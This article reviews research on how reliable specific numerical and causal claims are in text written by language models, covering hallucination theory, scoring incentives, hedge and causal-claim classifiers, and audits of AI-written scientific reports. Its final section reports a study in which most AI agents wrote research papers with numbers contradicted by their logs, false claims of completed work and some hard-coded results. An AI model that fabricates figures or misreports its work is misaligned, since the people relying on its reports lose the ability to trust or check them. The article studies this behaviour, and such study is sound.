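# Reliability of specific numerical and causal claims in text written by language models

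## Kinds of specific claim and why models make them without support

Language models write text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow what came before. People now use them to draft test reports, literature summaries and incident reviews, which are full of specific claims such as thresholds, percentages, p-values and causes. Readers normally take a specific number as a sign that somebody measured something. That inference is unsafe with text from a language model, because the model can produce the same sentence whether or not a measurement exists.

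Here is an invented example, with no real system or data behind it:

> Raising the alert threshold to 0.85 cut false alarms by 32% (p below 0.01) because operators had been overloaded.

Its nineteen words hold five claims of different kinds, and each would need its own evidence.

| Words | Kind of claim | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| "to 0.85" | a setting, meaning a number someone chose | the configuration file or the record of the change |
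| "false alarms by 32%" | a measured change | counts of false alarms before and after, over stated periods |
| "p below 0.01" | a test statistic | the output of a named test on those counts |
| "Raising … cut" | a causal claim | a comparison that rules out other reasons for the fall |
| "because operators had been overloaded" | a proposed mechanism | data on workload, and on how workload produced false alarms |

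The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance separated the two periods. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but a quieter month or a new sensor could still have caused the fall. The claimed mechanism has the least support. On the same data, a higher threshold produces fewer alerts whatever state the operators are in, so the last five words may explain nothing.

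### Four faults

A claim is unsupported when the available evidence doesn't adequately back it. Suppose a model writes that false alarms fell by 32% because of a change to the system. A reader who says the model "got the number wrong" may mean any of four faults. The figure is false if the logs show a fall of 23%. It is fabricated if nobody ever counted the false alarms, since fabrication means stating a value, source or result that nobody observed or produced. It is misattributed if it is a real number that measures something else, such as the fall in all alarms or the result of a different trial. Finally, the sentence can be stated more strongly than the evidence allows, even if every number in it is right. Even if false alarms did fall by 32% in the month after the change, the word "because" presents an untested hypothesis as an established finding.

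The faults overlap, but they call for different checks. A checker can catch a false value by comparing it with the log. A fabricated value has no log to compare it with, so the checker should ask for a record of the run or document that produced it. A careless check can miss a misattributed figure, since a search for "32%" will find it somewhere in the records. Overstatement leaves the figures unchanged, so a checker who looks only at figures will miss it.

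Researchers mostly use the word "hallucination" for both false and unsupported claims, but they define it differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean a plausible falsehood. The protocol in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* counts any output that a checker cannot verify in the source material, such as invented values and inaccurate attribution. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, applies the word only to unsupported real-world facts and passes cautiously worded answers. A correct guess at the 32% would be a hallucination under the psychiatry protocol but not under Kalai and colleagues' definition.

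A claim is unsupported if the writer had no good basis for it, even if it happens to be true. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A fourth attempt might have given the right date with no better basis than the other three, and someone who saw only that answer could not have told that it was a guess.

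Asking a question again in different words exposes some of these guesses. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) measured how consistent models' answers were across prompts and found over 50% inconsistency on benchmarks such as the medical benchmark Med-HALT. If a model answers correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another, its correct answer was partly luck. Agreement between answers is less informative, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The paper also found that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency rather than correctness, so they can miss these repeated errors.

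### Facts with no pattern behind them

Kalai and colleagues, at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give a statistical explanation of why models produce such answers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge body of text to give each passage a probability that resembles how often such passages occur. It picks up spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and the model can't infer it from the rest of the text. Even error-free text may omit the date, in which case the model has still learned that a date belongs in the sentence but has no basis for choosing one.

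To turn this into a bound, the argument compares writing valid statements with sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, where half the test items are valid and half are random errors. Any model that writes can also sort: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

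error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration at that cut-off, meaning the difference between the share of the model's output above it and the share of the training text above it.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the sorting error with the writing error for each kind of sorting mistake. A wrong statement above the cut-off adds at most 1/(2|E|) to the sorting error but at least 1/|E| to the writing error. If a valid statement falls below the cut-off, the model gave it too little probability. The model's total probability below the cut-off matches the training text's to within δ, so the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the cut-off. Few of those are valid, and each valid one gets little probability, so most of the missing probability goes to wrong statements. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large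 δ could improve its fit just by scaling its probabilities up or down on one side of the cut-off.

For facts with no pattern, one can estimate the floor from the training text itself by counting how many facts appear exactly once. Alan Turing's estimator takes their share as a measure of the missing mass, the probability that the next fact drawn from the same source is one the training text never contained. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

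hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as an example. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, in an obituary for instance, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Correction terms can lower this bound substantially. With 364 wrong dates per person and a hundred million training examples, it is about 18%, minus δ, a measure of the model's miscalibration. With one million examples, it drops below 8%. Country capitals appear so often that the share seen only once is close to zero, so the bound doesn't imply any minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

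The alert sentence is harder for a model to get right than a birthday. One company's false-alarm count for one month doesn't appear in any training text and can't be inferred from a general pattern. A model without the logs has learned only that such sentences tend to contain a tidy threshold (here 0.85), a two-digit percentage (32%) and a p-value under a customary limit (0.01).

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models hallucinate more when more facts appear only once in their training data. They trained very simple models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it, on 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that appeared just once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. They then trained small language models on synthetic biographies and,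 late in training, repeated 5% of the examples ten times. In T5-Small, this made calibration worse and cut hallucination by roughly 40%, without harming accuracy on direct questions. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition raised hallucination, while early repetition lowered it by 8 to 10%. The link between one-off facts and errors therefore holds when researchers control the training data, though these models are tiny by current standards and the effect of late repetition depends on the type of model.

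A later paper, *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026), shows that a model that innovates cannot avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. It defines innovation as the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose that at most K statements are true, that |U| statements are unseen, and that nothing distinguishes the unseen truths from the unseen falsehoods. Any given unseen statement is then true with probability at most K/|U|, which is tiny. So a model that innovates at all also hallucinates, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. Within this framework, only a model that repeats its training data avoids hallucination, and a larger corpus does not help if the model still innovates.

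Das and Srivastava also connect the result to missing mass by showing that the hallucination rate is at least the missing mass divided by K + 1, minus miscalibration and a small error term. With millions of facts, this lower bound is close to zero. The version in terms of innovation is far stronger, since nearly everything the model adds is false, but its premise is restrictive. The framework has no prompts, and it defines a "fact" as whatever the source of the training text contains. A model that correctly works out a percentage from two counts in its prompt innovates in this sense, even though its answer is right. In their more realistic experiment, with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the rates of new text and of hallucination rose together, but "hallucination" there meant text that a judge would not accept as a review.

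Having a model cover less ground may not always reduce its errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), which works in a related abstract setting, proves that for some collections of languages, no algorithm gets below a certain error rate, however little of the language it covers.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

The birthday bound applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues point out that a question-and-answer database with a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Later training could teach them to do so, and the second half of the account explains why this has only partly happened.

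Take a model with a 40% chance of being right on some question. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess then earns 0.4 points on average and silence earns nothing, so guessing wins, as it would at 1% confidence. Now let each error cost 3 points. The guess earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and silence, still at 0, is the better choice. If an error costs L points, a guess pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which for L = 3 is 75%. (The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, and so does the later version in *Nature*.)

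Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which a non-answer may earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors may earn 5 or 6.

The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the remaining 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but about 21% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with about 43% of GPT-5-mini's. When the prompt asked for a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%,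 which means fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were correct.

Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all 2025 models that now have successors. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, while its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained in penalized score, so a developer choosing by accuracy would drop the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for errors, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question.

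This is good evidence about which safeguards a leaderboard favours, but weaker evidence about what made the models guess, because the experiment does not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests that reward models, programs that score answers during training, may add to the problem. If they give higher scores to long and confident answers, training will favour detailed fabrication. That would directly affect numerical claims, since "by 32%" looks better informed than "somewhat". Web search supplies missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, accuracy scoring still favours a guess.

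### What the account leaves unexplained

Kalai and colleagues concede that the theory does not explain invented references well. Researchers publicise their papers, so most titles should appear many times in the training text, and few should appear only once. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The suggested reason is that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. This is plausible, but it does not predict how often models will invent references.

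The larger gap concerns numbers the model has in front of it, since a count of facts seen once cannot predict how often a model will copy such numbers wrongly. Suppose an agent, a language model that runs code and uses tools over many steps and then reports what it did, has an alert log open that shows a fall of 23%, but writes 32% in its report. The sorting argument can class this as an error of a "poor model", the heading Kalai and colleagues use for letter-counting errors. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. To explain this, they point to the way models read text in multi-letter chunks.

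Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed tests to distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge from failures to use knowledge the model has. In one test, the model must choose which of two similar scientists fits a description, and only one fact in the description tells them apart. Error rates on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations. Many of the errors came from models that gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately. The other test has 500 questions about everyday choices, each containing the constraint that determines the right answer. Gemini got 3.6% wrong, GPT 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. The typical error resembles advising someone to walk to a car wash because it is only 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car.

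Hu and colleagues argue that such errors occur because an association that is common in the training text outweighs the detail in the prompt. Their theorem assumes much of this explanation, since it supposes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers. Their behavioural results are more convincing. However, they designed their questions to trigger these errors, so the error rates do not carry over to ordinary reports. Their work suggests a possible cause of error in the alert log case, which is that the model replaces the figure in the file with a more usual-looking one.

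A model can withhold its guesses only if it can tell them from its knowledge, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can do this well. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. Finding them depends on how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one. On that measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most published results on factual questions lie between 0.70 and 0.85. In a simulation at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%. So models can abstain, as OpenAI argues, but many developers will not accept losing that many correct answers.

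When a model would be likely to answer differently if asked again, Yona and colleagues would rather it keep the answer and add a hedge, a word or phrase that expresses uncertainty. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a hedged mistake as a hypothesis. The hedges have to vary with the individual answers, because a reader who sees "may" in front of every figure cannot tell which ones to check. The scheme also misses wrong answers that the model would repeat with full confidence every time. Yona and colleagues see no remedy for those errors except giving the model more knowledge.

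## Separating hypotheses from claimed findings

A reader of model-written text first has to work out what it claims and whether each claim is presented as a hypothesis or a finding. This involves splitting the text into single claims, restoring the context each one needs, and labeling it as one or the other.

A single claim is one that can be true or false as a whole. "Cut false alarms by 32%" contains two claims, one about how much false alarms fell and one about the cause. A claim taken out of its sentence often loses its hedges and the site, period or baseline it depended on. The checker should restore these from the surrounding text and write "unstated" for any detail the text doesn't give, because a plausible guess would add another unsupported claim.

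Five labels are enough for most reports. A setting is a number someone chose. A hypothesis is a claim the writer proposes for testing. An inference is a conclusion the writer draws from findings without testing it separately. The other two labels are for findings, which the writer presents as established. One covers findings from the writer's own work, and the other covers findings from a source, which the text should name.

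The invented sentence "Raising the alert threshold to 0.85 cut false alarms by 32% (p below 0.01) because operators had been overloaded" contains six claims.

| Claim with its context restored | How the writer presents it | Label on the sentence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Someone raised the alert threshold to 0.85 from an unstated value | setting | setting |
| False alarms fell by 32% between two unstated periods | finding from own work | finding from own work, record missing |
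| An unnamed test of that fall gave p below 0.01 | finding from own work | finding from own work, record missing |
| The higher threshold caused the fall | finding from own work | inference |
| Operators had been overloaded before the change | finding from own work | hypothesis |
| The overload explains why the higher threshold worked | finding from own work | hypothesis |

The final clause of the sentence contains two claims. The word "because" presupposes that operators had been overloaded, so a reader judging the explanation can easily miss that nobody has shown the overload either. In the last three rows, the writer presents the claims more strongly than their labels justify, so those are the claims to query first. The labels are provisional because new evidence, such as workload records, could turn the fifth claim into a finding. If the same sentence appeared in a literature summary,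 the 32% would be a finding from a source, and the checker would look for a citation instead of a log.

### Cues in the wording

Modal verbs such as "may" and "might" usually mark a hypothesis or an inference. Among reporting verbs, "we measured" introduces a finding, "we suspect" a hypothesis, and "this suggests" an inference. The past tense in "false alarms fell" describes one event, the present tense in "higher thresholds reduce false alarms" states a general rule, and "would reduce" makes a prediction. The most useful cue is named evidence, such as a log file, a run or a citation, because the checker can look it up.

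A hedge usually applies to only part of a sentence, which linguists call its scope. In "False alarms fell by 32%, possibly because operators had been overloaded", "possibly" applies to the explanation but not to the 32% figure. When splitting the sentence into separate claims, the checker should attach the hedge only to the explanation.

Much of the early work on detecting hedges used BioScope, a collection of biological texts with speculation and negation marked, or came out of CoNLL-2010, a competition to build systems that find expressions of uncertainty. *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Elaborate grammatical features barely improved the competition systems, and the main difficulty was that the same cue word means different things in different contexts. Later models that learned to find a cue and its scope together did better than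 models that learned the two tasks separately.

Ningrum and colleagues also compared systems for detecting uncertainty, using 975 sentences from 312 articles. Of these sentences, 434 expressed uncertainty, so calling every sentence certain would have been right about 55% of the time. Their rule-based system, UnScientify, matches word patterns and then checks the rest of the sentence for anything that cancels them. It classified 80.8% of the sentences correctly, compared with 79.9% for RoBERTa, a small language model they trained on the task, and at most 73.8% for GPT-4, which was given only a prompt. UnScientify found 96% of the uncertain sentences, but 29% of the sentences it flagged were not uncertain. The researchers had picked some of the test sentences by searching for known cue words, which probably favoured a system built on such words. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may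 do better.

UnScientify also records whose uncertainty a sentence expresses. "Earlier trials left the effect unclear" is a confident statement about other people's results, so a checker who treats "unclear" as a hedge on the writer's own finding will mislabel it.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as doubt. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract phrases expressing uncertainty about each finding in a set of radiology reports. Some of the phrases it returned described the finding's onset, size or severity. It also returned "difficult to assess" 11 times, and the researchers removed these cases because the phrase concerns how well the radiologist could see. Other researchers might have kept them, since a poor view is also a good reason to doubt a finding.

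### Classifiers for causal language

Hedge detectors don't distinguish causal claims from claims of association. *Detecting Causal Language Use in Science Findings* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2019) presents a classifier that sorts the conclusions of scientific papers into causal, conditionally causal, correlational or neither. *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies* (Wang and Yu, 2025) lists the cues. "Increase", "lead to" and "effective in" mark a causal claim. Adding "may" or "appear to" makes the claim conditional, and "associated with" or "linked with" makes it correlational. "Can" doesn't weaken a claim in this scheme, so "can cut false alarms" counts as fully causal.

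Wang and Yu merged the conditional and correlational classes, reasoning that general readers often can't tell them apart. With this change, their version of the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.89. Macro-F1 is the average of each class's F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For the causal class, precision is the share of sentences labelled causal that really are causal, and recall is the share of causal sentences that the classifier finds. Chatbots did not match such specialised classifiers at first. *Can ChatGPT Understand Causal Language in Science Claims?* (2023) found ChatGPT far behind them on the four-way task.

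These scores depend on the field. Norouzi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing causal claims*, trained the language model BERT on sentences from social science papers and also reached 0.89 on new sentences from the same field. When they trained it on general text instead, it scored 0.74 on the social science sentences. An existing classifier run on incident reviews or test reports would probably score closer to 0.74.

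The two projects also treat hedged causes differently. Norouzi and colleagues count "Violent media may cause viewers to perceive greater anger" as causal, while Wang and Yu's merged scheme would put it among the correlations. Neither scheme keeps hedged causal claims in their own class, so someone separating hypotheses from findings needs the original four classes or a separate check for modal verbs.

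Norouzi and colleagues' model often mistook hypothetical scenarios, conditional statements and descriptions of experimental set-ups for causal claims. The few causal sentences it missed tended to use indirect wording such as "sensitive to". Some of these sentences are also hard for people to classify, and the annotator set aside 11% of them as possibly ambiguous for the whole team to decide.

Performance drops further when causal claims are rare. In *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026), annotators labeled 30,000 short passages from medical abstracts, and 13% of the passages contained a causal claim. The best classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.74 for the causal class. The best model working from a prompt alone, Llama 3.3 70B, reached 0.41. It found 64% of the causal passages, but 70% of the passages it flagged were not causal. Newer models may do better,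 but disagreement among the annotators makes it hard to say how much better is possible. They agreed on 90% of passages, but they would have agreed on about 81% by chance because most passages are not causal. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.48.

The labels in PubMedCausal also cover reasons for decisions, not just physical causes. In one passage, the annotators marked the fact that patients tolerate an examination well as the cause of the decision to recommend it. More importantly for reports full of figures, the researchers removed every passage that contained a number, so their scores are not direct evidence about sentences like the one about the alert threshold.

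Causal cue words also appear in denials. "Raising the threshold did not cut false alarms" contains a causal verb but denies the effect. Webis' *Causality Detection*, an overview of datasets and models for this task, lists a 2025 dataset as the first to separate sentences that assert a cause, deny one, or do neither. The dataset's annotators reached a kappa of 0.74. With error rates like these, a classifier can help find candidate claims in a long document, but a person should assign the labels.

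### What the wording cannot show

Even a perfect classifier would only identify what a writer asserts, and writers choose their words for reasons other than evidence. Wang and Yu applied their classifier to the conclusions of 81,132 observational studies. Less experienced authors and smaller teams used causal language more often, even after adjustment for study design, topic and journal. Wang and Yu did not measure the strength of each paper's evidence, so differences in data quality could explain some of the gap.

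The connection between wording and evidence is even looser in text written by language models. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's hedges mark its errors when it hasn't been asked to state its confidence. Five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered 142 factual questions. Each question was asked both in full and without the name it depended on, so a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", or a plain statement) or assertive ("definitely").

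Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge. Discarding every hedged answer would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%.

The paper summarises this with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has more cautious wording than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance. A simpler calculation, which classes answers only as hedged or not hedged, shows that the value is low because most pairs tie. Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so only the wrong answer is hedged in about 22% of pairs, and only the right answer in about 8%. The remaining 70% are ties, which gives 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57, close to the paper's figure for all three levels.

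When the name was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of prompts and guessed on the rest. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong guesses and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or the assumption behind the answer.

The 75.3% figure counts weak hedges such as "likely" as no hedge. It varied between models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super, and the study included no proprietary models. The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging, but many people also ask for concise reports.

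A model's stated confidence, when asked for, may be a worse guide to accuracy than the hedges in its text. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, put 200 questions to four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions were designed to trigger fabrication, with subjects such as nonexistent people, fictional diseases or invented citations. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, so fabrications usually got higher confidence than correct answers. A reader could in principle reverse such a signal, but this pattern may hold only for small models or for this mix of questions. In Sadi and colleagues' study, which used larger models and mostly ordinary quiz and exam questions, hedges were weakly associated with wrong answers.

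In longer texts, models can hedge too much without saying what they are unsure of. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with 150 essays by people. The study distinguishes genuine markers, which limit a claim or point to its basis, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds cautious but does neither. Model essays contained 0.114 markers of performed hesitancy per sentence, about twice the rate of human experts (0.057) and other human writers (0.058). They contained 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts' essays (0.283) but more than the other writers' (0.182).

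Bakhshi prompted the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably raised their rate of genuine markers. A language model also did the labelling, with no systematic comparison against human coders, so the exact rates are less certain than the distinction itself. A checker can apply the distinction by asking what a hedge limits. For example, "at the two sites with complete logs" limits a claim to those sites, while "the picture is complex" could accompany any claim.

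A model may choose the wrong word for a probability even when it is given that probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, samples from simulated predictions. They asked the models to describe each prediction with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and to rate its certainty on a similar scale. The models mostly chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but the order of their phrases did not reliably match the order of the probabilities. Their certainty ratings were considerably worse. Giving them the exact summary figures did not fix this. A reader therefore can't assume that "very likely" in a model's report means a higher probability than "likely" elsewhere in it.

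Mason and Anand also give a formal argument that a model's answer alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose someone asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline. A model that sees only the question must behave the same way in both cases. To be honest with probability at least 1 − ε in each case, it would have to report a conclusion with at least that probability and decline with at least that probability. These probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, so no such model exists. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the model sees only the question. A search result or database entry could let the model tell the two cases apart, and a reader who sees only a fluent answer needs the same kind of outside evidence.

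### How accurate each kind of statement was in Kosmos reports

The labels are more useful if some kinds of claim fail more often than others. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each kind of claim in its evaluation of an AI system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes scientific reports. Each statement in these reports cites either a paper or a notebook of code.

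The team sorted 102 statements from three reports by origin, much like the labels above. Statements from data analysis correspond to findings from own work, statements from the literature to findings from a source, and "synthesis" statements, which interpret the two together, to inferences. Expert scientists marked a statement "Supported" if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and "Refuted" if they got a different result.

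The experts judged 79.4% of all the statements accurate. They rated as accurate 85.5% of those from the system's own data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature and 57.9% of those from synthesis, where the system interpreted results.

The sample is very small. The percentages are consistent with 47 of 55 data-analysis statements, 23 of 28 literature statements and 11 of 19 synthesis statements. If the statements are treated as independent, those counts give 95% intervals of about 74% to 92% for data analysis and 36% to 77% for synthesis. The true uncertainty is larger, because statements from the same report can share a mistake and the developers chose the three reports. The evidence suggests that inferences deserve the most suspicion, but it doesn't give a reliable failure rate for them.

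The experts also did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they judged whether each statement was accurate, not whether the cited evidence supported it. A statement could be judged accurate even if its citation led to an irrelevant notebook.

### Testing three hypotheses from Kosmos

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, treated three of Kosmos's claims about radiation biology as hypotheses. They tested each against a null comparison, which shows what results to expect by chance if the claim is wrong. Kosmos had named particular genes as predictors, so they counted how often randomly chosen genes from the same data predicted the outcome at least as well.

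| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA-damage genes before irradiation predicts how strongly the genes controlled by the protein p53 respond | 4 cell lines | rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | refuted |
| The activity of the gene OGT predicts the response of a group of genes that radiation represses | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | not supported |
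| The activity of the gene CDO1 predicts the response of a group of genes that radiation switches on | the same 16 cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts the return of prostate cancer after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | 248 patients | concordance index 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66% for the index; 37.4% for the ratio | uncertain |

The table has four rows because it lists OGT and CDO1 separately, although they formed a single hypothesis. This shows the failure of OGT, which Nusrat and Nusrat leave out of their overall tally of one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one.

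A checker should leave the DNA-damage hypothesis labelled as a hypothesis without support, rather than call it refuted. The data cover only four cell lines, which is too few to rule it out. They also could not have confirmed it at the usual 5% level by the standard test, because four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect match, in either direction, would arise by chance one time in twelve, or about 8%.

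The CDO1 result is the strongest of the four, but it comes from the same data that Kosmos analysed. If 0.39% of genes predict as well as CDO1, a dataset with 20,000 genes would contain about 78 such genes, and a system searching for a good predictor could easily find one. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they should ideally have used independent data, and that their tests can confirm an association but not a cause.

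The strength of the evidence for the prostate score depends on the comparison used. The concordance index is the share of usable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapsed first, so chance gives 0.5. The score's 0.613 is modest, but few random scores matched it. The hazard ratio of 2.46 means that each one-point rise in the score went with about two and a half times the risk of relapse. An ordinary test against "no effect" gave this ratio a p-value of 0.007, yet more than a third of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. The small p-value is evidence that the score has some connection with relapse, but it doesn't show that these 12 genes predict relapse better than 12 genes chosen at random.

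Someone with the alert logs could make a similar comparison by computing the change in false alarms between each pair of consecutive months in which nobody changed the threshold. If a third of those pairs showed a fall of 32% or more, the fall after the threshold change would not be unusual, however small its p-value.

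## How often agents report results their records do not support

The experts who rated Kosmos's statements did not see the code behind them. When an agent provides its code and logs with its report, a reviewer can check the report against them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026, *Into the Unknown*) did this for 135 research papers written by agents. Of these, 114 (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match the code or its numbers conflicted with the logs.

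### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own published or recent papers, in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. All the follow-ups needed only computation, and as far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of them.

Nine agents attempted every problem. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a specification with rules of conduct, one of which required every number in the new paper to trace to a log entry. The agents could search the internet, had no time limit, and each submitted a paper with its code and logs.

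Lee and colleagues turned the rules of conduct into a checklist of integrity items for each problem, which the scientists could correct. GPT-6 Astra graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three gradings. Other items covered whether the submission was complete and whether it met the scientist's own standard. No submission passed all of them. The table gives the integrity results as numbers of submissions, out of 15 for each agent.

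| Agent | Passed every integrity item | Passed at least 90% of items | Reported numbers that contradict the evidence | Falsely claimed completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
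| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| All agents, out of 135 | 21 | 31 | 85 | 68 |

A submission had to pass every item because each one covers a fault that would make the work untrustworthy on its own. For example, if an agent invented its baseline results, the comparison could not be trusted even if the agent described its code accurately.

The rule is strict because the checklists averaged nearly 18 integrity items per submission. If an agent had a 95% chance of passing each item and failures were independent, it would pass every item about 40% of the time. In practice, failures cluster in the same submissions. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 89% of its items, which would make about 12% of its submissions clean if failures were independent, but 40% were clean.

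With checklists of this length, the looser 90% rule usually allows one failed item. It raises the number of passes from 21 to 31, so 104 of the 135 submissions still fail. A single failed item per submission therefore doesn't explain why six agents had no passes. Fifteen papers per agent is a small sample. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate runs from about 45% to 92%, and an agent with no passes in 15 attempts could have a true rate as high as 22%.

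A pass also covers only a few headline figures, because the judge had only about 2.4 items per submission on whether numbers could be traced to the logs. It did not check most of the other figures. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent omitted or inadequately supplied at least one required file or record, such as the training log for each random seed.

### What failed

An integrity check can fail because of an invented experiment or a wrong detail in the methods section. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026) reviewed all 540 released judgments, four for each submission, to separate these cases. After the four gradings were combined, 469 of the 2,376 integrity items had failed.

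Items on whether the code matched the paper failed most often, at 52%. The failure rate was 38% for items on whether numbers could be traced, 32% for disclosing what the agent had held fixed, 27% for keeping to the method stated in advance, and 26% for claims about what the agent had run. The judge rarely found more blatant misconduct. The failure rate was 8% for honest treatment of the baseline, 5% for selective reporting, and 1% for hard-coded values, which are results typed into the code and presented as computed.

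These percentages are shares of items rather than submissions. A single failed item flags a submission, even if the submission passed other items of the same type. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of the 135 submissions, or 67%.

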